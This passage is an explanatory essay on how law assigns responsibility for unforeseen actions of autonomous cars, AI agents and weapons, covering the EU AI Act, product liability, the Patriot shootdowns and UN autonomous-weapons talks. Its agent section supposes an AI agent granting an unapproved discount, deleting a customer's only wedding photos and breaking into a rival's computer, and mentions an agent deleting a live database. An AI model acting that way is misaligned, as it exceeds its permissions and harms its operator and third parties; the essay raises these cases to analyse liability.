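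Consultations in 2025 dealt with the safety principles, the permits and the marketing terms that only authorised cars may use. A further call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, covered authorisation and the duties of users-in-charge. It left the government to decide how a transition demand should work, including how long people need and how a car should get the attention of someone who cannot hear an alarm. The fairness of the rule depends on these decisions, because a person who has been reading for an hour becomes fully responsible for the driving when the transition period ends. A short period could recreate the problem that the immunity was meant to solve.

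### The European Union's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but makes companies responsible for giving the overseer a job a person can realistically do. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules, and the Act does not cover purely military systems.

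Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

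These articles cover most of what an operator needs to be an effective safeguard: information, an understanding of how the system works, authority and the means to act. They do not expressly mention time. A company could therefore claim to comply if it gave an employee training and a stop button but only four seconds per decision, although one could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" without enough time to intervene.

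The Act requires the overseer to detect unexpected behaviour, which is easier than predicting it. Detection may be enough for a system that ranks job applicants, since the employer can usually correct a bad ranking before rejecting anyone.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. For now, an employer that ignores Articles 14 and 26 does not break the Act, though a court might still consider the employer negligent.

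The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to bring negligence claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Whether a careless operator has to pay therefore depends on each country's law.

### Products that keep learning

The EU has gone further with manufacturers in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. The preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any resulting harm.

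In Matthias's example, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Under the old rules, the manufacturer might have argued that the defect arose after the pet left the factory. This defence no longer works if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. The child's family would not have to show that the manufacturer foresaw the gallop. If the pet is too complicated for the family to prove a defect, but a defect is likely, the court can presume one.

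Manufacturers keep one defence that depends on foresight. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. It is hard to see how it would apply to a machine designed to do things its makers don't expect, since they know that it will learn something, even if they might not know what.

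The directive also differs from Florida law in how it treats a careless operator. If a defect and another person's carelessness both cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then seek a contribution from the other person. Given the Benavides jury's findings, a European manufacturer could owe all $129 million in compensation instead of a third of it, though probably no punitive damages.

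The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not damage to property or loss of data used only for work.

### When a software agent does something unexpected

Suppose a photography studio gives an AI agent access to its email and customer files. The owner asks it to answer routine messages and free up storage. The agent offers one customer a large discount that the owner never approved, and deletes another customer's only wedding photographs.

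The studio cannot defend itself by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 similarly bars anyone sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they did not cause it.

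Under contract law, whether the discount binds the studio usually depends more on what the customer could reasonably believe than on what the owner foresaw. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, which countries may copy, treats an automated system's actions as those of the person using it. It makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A customer can probably keep a 10% discount but should suspect a mistake if the discount is 99%.

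Courts have also looked at what people knew when they set a program up. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked mainly at the knowledge of the programmer who had written the pricing rules, and found that he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, because the programmer's intentions are in the rules, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that decides how to carry out a vague instruction.

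Deleting the photographs is a matter of negligence. The owner could not have known which files the agent would delete, but losing data is a well-known kind of harm, especially since the reports of an agent deleting a live database. If a backup costs $10 a month, and there is a 0.5% chance each month of losing photographs worth $5,000 to a customer, the expected monthly loss is $25. That is more than the backup costs, so a reasonable owner makes the backup. As people report more accidents with agents, owners will find it harder to claim that similar ones were unforeseeable, so their duty will grow even if the agents get no worse.

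In the EU, the couple might also have a claim against the agent's developer under the new directive, because the photographs are personal. The studio could not claim for its own accounts. If the owner later used the agent to rank job applicants, the studio would become the deployer of a high-risk system and, from December 2027, would have to assign a competent person to oversee it. A hobbyist using the same agent purely at home would not have that duty.

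If the agent broke into a rival studio's computer to look at its prices, the owner would probably not be guilty of hacking, which normally requires intending to get access and knowing that it is unauthorised. That would change if the owner had seen the agent do this before and told it to carry on.

These rules leave some victims with nobody to sue. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales warned that the autonomy of AI systems could make causation or a guilty state of mind hard to prove, and that harm might occur for which no person is liable. This is the legal version of the responsibility gap. Legislators can close it more easily than philosophers can close the moral version, because legislators can make someone pay compensation without deciding that the person deserves blame.

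### How much foresight each regime demands

| Rules | What the operator has to foresee | If nobody could have foreseen the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The kind of harm that a reasonable person would expect | The victim usually bears the loss |
| Serious crimes | A serious risk that was known or obvious | Usually no conviction |
| Product liability | Nothing, though carelessness can affect who pays | The manufacturer may have to pay if the product was defective |
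| Britain's 2024 Act | Nothing about the car's driving until a transition demand runs out | Under the 2018 Act, the insurer pays first |
| EU AI Act | Enough about the system's limits to notice when it goes wrong | National law decides |
| Contract | Commitments that the agent might plausibly make | The commitment often binds the operator |

None of these regimes requires an operator to predict a machine's exact actions. The contract rules come closest, since a firm can be bound by a particular promise it never expected its agent to make. But a firm can limit what its agent may promise, which is much easier than predicting what the agent will say.

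The regimes differ most over a person who relies on the machine and looks away. An American driver in McGee's position is liable for not watching, while a user-in-charge in an authorised British car could look away for the same 11 seconds without committing a driving offence. The British user may be no better at predicting what the car will do, but a regulator has approved it to drive unwatched. So if the car hits someone, the first question will be whether the company and the regulator should have foreseen the crash.

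## How the law of war treats commanders and weapon operators

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires a forecast of an attack's effects before anyone fires, whereas courts usually consider what an operator should have foreseen only after something has gone wrong. An attack can be unlawful because its planners had no proper basis for their forecast.

### A forecast before every attack

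The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of the same rules as customary law. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it
- call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage
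- cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive

The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Because the rule depends on expectations, a commander can break it even if the attack hurts nobody, and can comply with it even if his forecast is badly wrong. In 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's troops burned much of northern Norway as they retreated, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The Soviets did not, but a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because the destruction had seemed necessary given what he knew at the time.

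Suppose a commander wants to send an autonomous weapon against a radar station near a clinic. The weapon will either destroy the radar and harm nobody, or hit the clinic and kill 40 people. If the chance of hitting the clinic is 1%, the expected loss is 0.4 lives. If it is 20%, the expected loss is 8. The law sets no number of deaths that destroying a radar would justify, but a commander who cannot tell whether the expected loss is closer to 0.4 or 8 can hardly judge whether it is excessive. The protocol also bans attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as it requires.

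The commander has to forecast the weapon's effects but not its route. This is a form of what the UNIDIR study calls operational predictability, because it concerns one particular use. A commander can often make the forecast easier by limiting the attack, for example by shortening the search. Suppose civilian vehicles that the weapon might mistake for targets enter its search area about once every five hours. The weapon has about a 10% chance of meeting one if it searches for half an hour and about an 86% chance if it searches for ten hours.

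Limits of this kind matter even more when nobody can monitor the weapon. The duty to cancel an attack arises when a problem becomes apparent, but an operator who has lost contact with the weapon cannot see one, so the precautions have to come before launch.

### When a wrong forecast is a crime

Most wrong forecasts in war are not crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. In general, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted this knowledge requirement as near certainty, which excludes people who only took a serious risk.

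The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

An operator whose weapon does something truly surprising is therefore not a war criminal under either standard, and neither are many careless operators. In 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because, it said, nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The attack involved no autonomous weapon, so the problem of serious harm without a guilty state of mind is older than such weapons.

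Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report them.

The "should have known" standard covers commanders who were careless about finding things out, but only when their forces committed a crime. A weapon that behaves unexpectedly cannot commit one, because a machine has no state of mind. If a weapon kills civilians and no human has committed a crime, the commander is not responsible under this rule.

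| Situation | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks civilians for a reason nobody could have foreseen | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The operator launches it knowing that it will hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty if they should have known and did too little |
| The operator launches it knowing that it often mistakes buses for troop carriers | Guilty if recklessness is enough; doubtful at the ICC | Depends on whether the operator committed a crime |
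| The commander orders the launch, knowing that it will hit civilians, and hides this from the operator | Probably not guilty | Guilty of their own crime |

The third situation is the most worrying because it is probably the most common way for an unreliable weapon to kill civilians. An army could reduce the problem by recording all failures and telling its operators about them. The more operators know about a weapon's failures, the harder it is for them to claim they didn't know what would happen next time.

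A state must pay compensation for violations by its armed forces, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. But if its forces took proper precautions and a civilian died anyway, there may have been no violation. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for some harm in war even when no individual is criminally responsible.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

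The Patriot is an air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch interceptors by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people aboard. In both cases the operators' screens had shown a missile.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft seemed to be heading for the battery. The system also sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

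Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry in 2004. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic around them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

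The inquiry also criticised the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover the many types used worldwide rather than the specific threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew did not know that, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

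On 2 April, Patriot interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, which stopped them from firing. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready. The order was meant only as preparation, but standby was all that had kept the system from firing automatically, and it fired. The missile on the screen was apparently a false track. Much like the captain who flew through 5,000 feet, the people involved gave a reasonable command without realising what it would do in the current mode.

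In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. The Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The task force also found that electronic identification had worked poorly and that air defence units shared too little information. It found that the system was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust its software, and recommended giving operators more awareness and control.

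The Patriot seems much more reliable when its errors are counted per sortie than per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly, while the rate per engagement is closer to what an operator needs when the screen shows a missile and there is a minute left to decide, though no operator could have known that rate at the start of the war.

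The US Army as an organisation had more reason to foresee the shootdowns than the soldiers at the screens did. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the army, wrote in 2017 that tests had revealed the system's problems with misclassification years earlier. Engineers had not properly fixed these problems, and operators' training had not covered them.

The rules on civilian harm do not protect an army's own pilots, so these cases were not war crimes. If the Tornado had been an airliner, those rules would have applied, but the battery's crew would still have lacked the intent and knowledge required for a war crime. They would also have had little opportunity for further checks in the one minute available. More useful precautions were available earlier to the people who set the classification criteria, wrote the training and sent the battery into the field without its communications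 equipment.

### What US policy asks of operators

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapons' safety rules and the rules of engagement.

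The directive gives most of the work of prediction to the people who build and test the weapons. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that they:

- "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against an enemy who adapts
- finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator
- are robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences

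The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by clearly showing which actions the system will perform and which are left to them. It must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface that met this standard would have shown the Patriot crew that making the launchers ready would cause them to fire.

This is a sensible division of labour. An operator cannot test a weapon against the many tricks an enemy might use, but can decide where and for how long it should fight. The weak point is the requirement to stop or ask, which works only if the weapon detects that it is outside its limits. With a clock and a satellite receiver, a weapon can usually detect that it has flown too long or too far, but detecting that it has misclassified a Tornado jet is much harder.

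The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval if they select only equipment as targets, but they must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and interfaces. The Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption in many uses. The exemption makes sense for a base facing 50 missiles at once, when nobody could approve each shot. But a defensive weapon that targets only equipment can still kill people, as in the 2003 shootdowns, because a targeted aircraft may have a pilot inside.

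The directive does not define "appropriate", so operators cannot tell from it in advance whether they are exercising enough human judgment. Some flexibility is useful, though, because the right amount is different for a missile attack that lasts a minute and a drone patrol that lasts a day.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was therefore 3 September. The 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December, though the Pentagon may have written a new one without releasing it.

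CSIS argues that the update should also cover software that assigns targets to many weapons, since such software can select and engage targets just as a drone can. An operator who supervises this software may have to anticipate what hundreds of drones will do at once. CSIS still wants the military to start experimenting with more autonomy immediately.

Congress may add its own requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of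 target, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses.

Those records could help operators more than the phrase about responsibility does. A Patriot crew that could see records of earlier misclassifications would have had a reason to hesitate, but telling the crew it was ultimately responsible would have given it no new information. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work as anticipated, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The language was then only a committee's proposal. It becomes law only if Congress passes it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto.

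### "Predictable" in the UN drafts

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva drafted elements of possible international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. It worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block proposed wording.

The 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, prohibited using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also asked states to ensure that the effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", which at least makes clear who needs the foresight. The draft did not contain the word "predictable".

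The December draft also helped those people by saying that states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It said states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through real-time learning. This would solve much of the problem of the general whose weapons had learned different things in different wars.

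The word "predictable" was back by July 2026, and the chair then proposed changing how the draft used it.

| Date | Draft | Treatment of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Rolling text | Effects must be "adequately anticipated"; no use of "predictable" |
| July 2026 | Draft report | Weapons must be "adequately predictable and reliable" in how they identify, select and engage targets |
| August 2026 | Chair's suggestions | Removes the qualifier; effects must be predictable as well as operation |
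| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Keeps the concepts and adds an explanation of what they require |

The July wording comes from the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged states to keep it. The draft also required weapons to be traceable and explainable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's reasons and the debate that followed. It is a machine-generated transcript, so the exact words are less certain than the positions.

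Türkiye objected to dropping "adequately". It argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and that someone could read the new text as demanding a guarantee that nobody can give for a complex system. France also wanted the qualifier back. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" with a suitable qualifier, but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which it thought had no agreed meaning.

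Russia raised a similar objection to the concepts in general and said it could not accept them without definitions. The United States objected to any abstract duty to understand a weapon, because the law of war contains no such rule. It proposed testing the weapon's reliability so that people could understand and use it in line with the existing rules on attacks. Its proposed text did not use the word "predictable".

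Pakistan gave the clearest argument for keeping the word. Another paragraph asked people to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate its behaviour, and their judgement means little if the weapon behaves inconsistently. Pakistan added that investigators could not hold anyone accountable if they could not trace and explain what the weapon had done. Brazil and the ICRC made similar arguments.

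Türkiye is right that nobody can promise perfect predictability, but "adequately" is useful only if it is clear what the prediction must be adequate for. The obvious answer is judging whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, as the law already requires. A weapon could pass this test even if nobody knew which tank it would attack first, but could fail if nobody knew whether it would attack tanks or ambulances.

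The chair was also right to include effects. A weapon that always attacks the hottest engine within a square kilometre operates completely predictably, but its effects depend on whose engine is hottest. A swarm of drones confined to an area containing only enemy warships can have predictable effects even if its operation is unpredictable. If states have to choose one requirement, predictable effects are closer to what the law of war protects. Predictable operation is still useful evidence about effects, and it helps friendly forces stay out of the way.

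On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft that kept the disputed concepts, according to another machine-generated United Nations transcript. Austria and Brazil regretted that he had removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Delegates could still change the draft's wording. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

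The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that attacks it may change from one moment to the next. People therefore cannot always tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon. This also makes prediction harder, because testers may never have tried the combination an operator ends up using.

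### New limits or existing law

The dispute is partly about whether to ban some weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target when the commander launches the weapon but no longer be one when the weapon arrives. A tank's status is much less likely to change, so a forecast about it stays valid for longer.

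This proposal would make the commander's forecast easier without requiring anyone to measure predictability. It would also rule out some attacks that existing law allows, such as sending an autonomous weapon against soldiers in a trench with no civilians nearby. The ICRC replies that even in that case, the weapon might attack someone wounded or surrendering.

States that prefer existing law can point out that it already bans indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If a commander cannot anticipate a weapon's effects well enough to judge proportionality, using it is unlawful now, and a new ban on the same conduct might add only confusion. These states can also argue that trained commanders have always worked with uncertainty, as they do with artillery, and that a strict rule might prohibit a weapon that would kill fewer civilians.

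These are good arguments against demanding certainty, but weaker ones against having any new rules. Armies have fired artillery for centuries and have detailed tables of how far shells stray. A commander who uses a new learning weapon may have nothing comparable, and existing law does not specify how much testing would make up for this. International criminal law also largely does not cover the careless operator in the table above. More specific duties to test weapons, limit their use and train operators would apply before anyone died, without the need to prove what somebody knew.

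States also disagreed about whether individuals must always be accountable. The December draft required states to ensure "individual accountability" for the use of these weapons. Türkiye wanted to weaken this requirement because it considers the law unsettled on who is criminally responsible when a weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Its caution is understandable, since a duty to always find an accountable individual could encourage armies to blame an operator who could not have foreseen the attack. But the same draft asked states to provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and it is fairer to hold an operator responsible if they have these.

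Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the adopted report as incomplete but sufficient to begin negotiating a treaty, and many governments agreed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

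When the convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026, they too needed consensus, so they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. On 21 November they instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. They will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.
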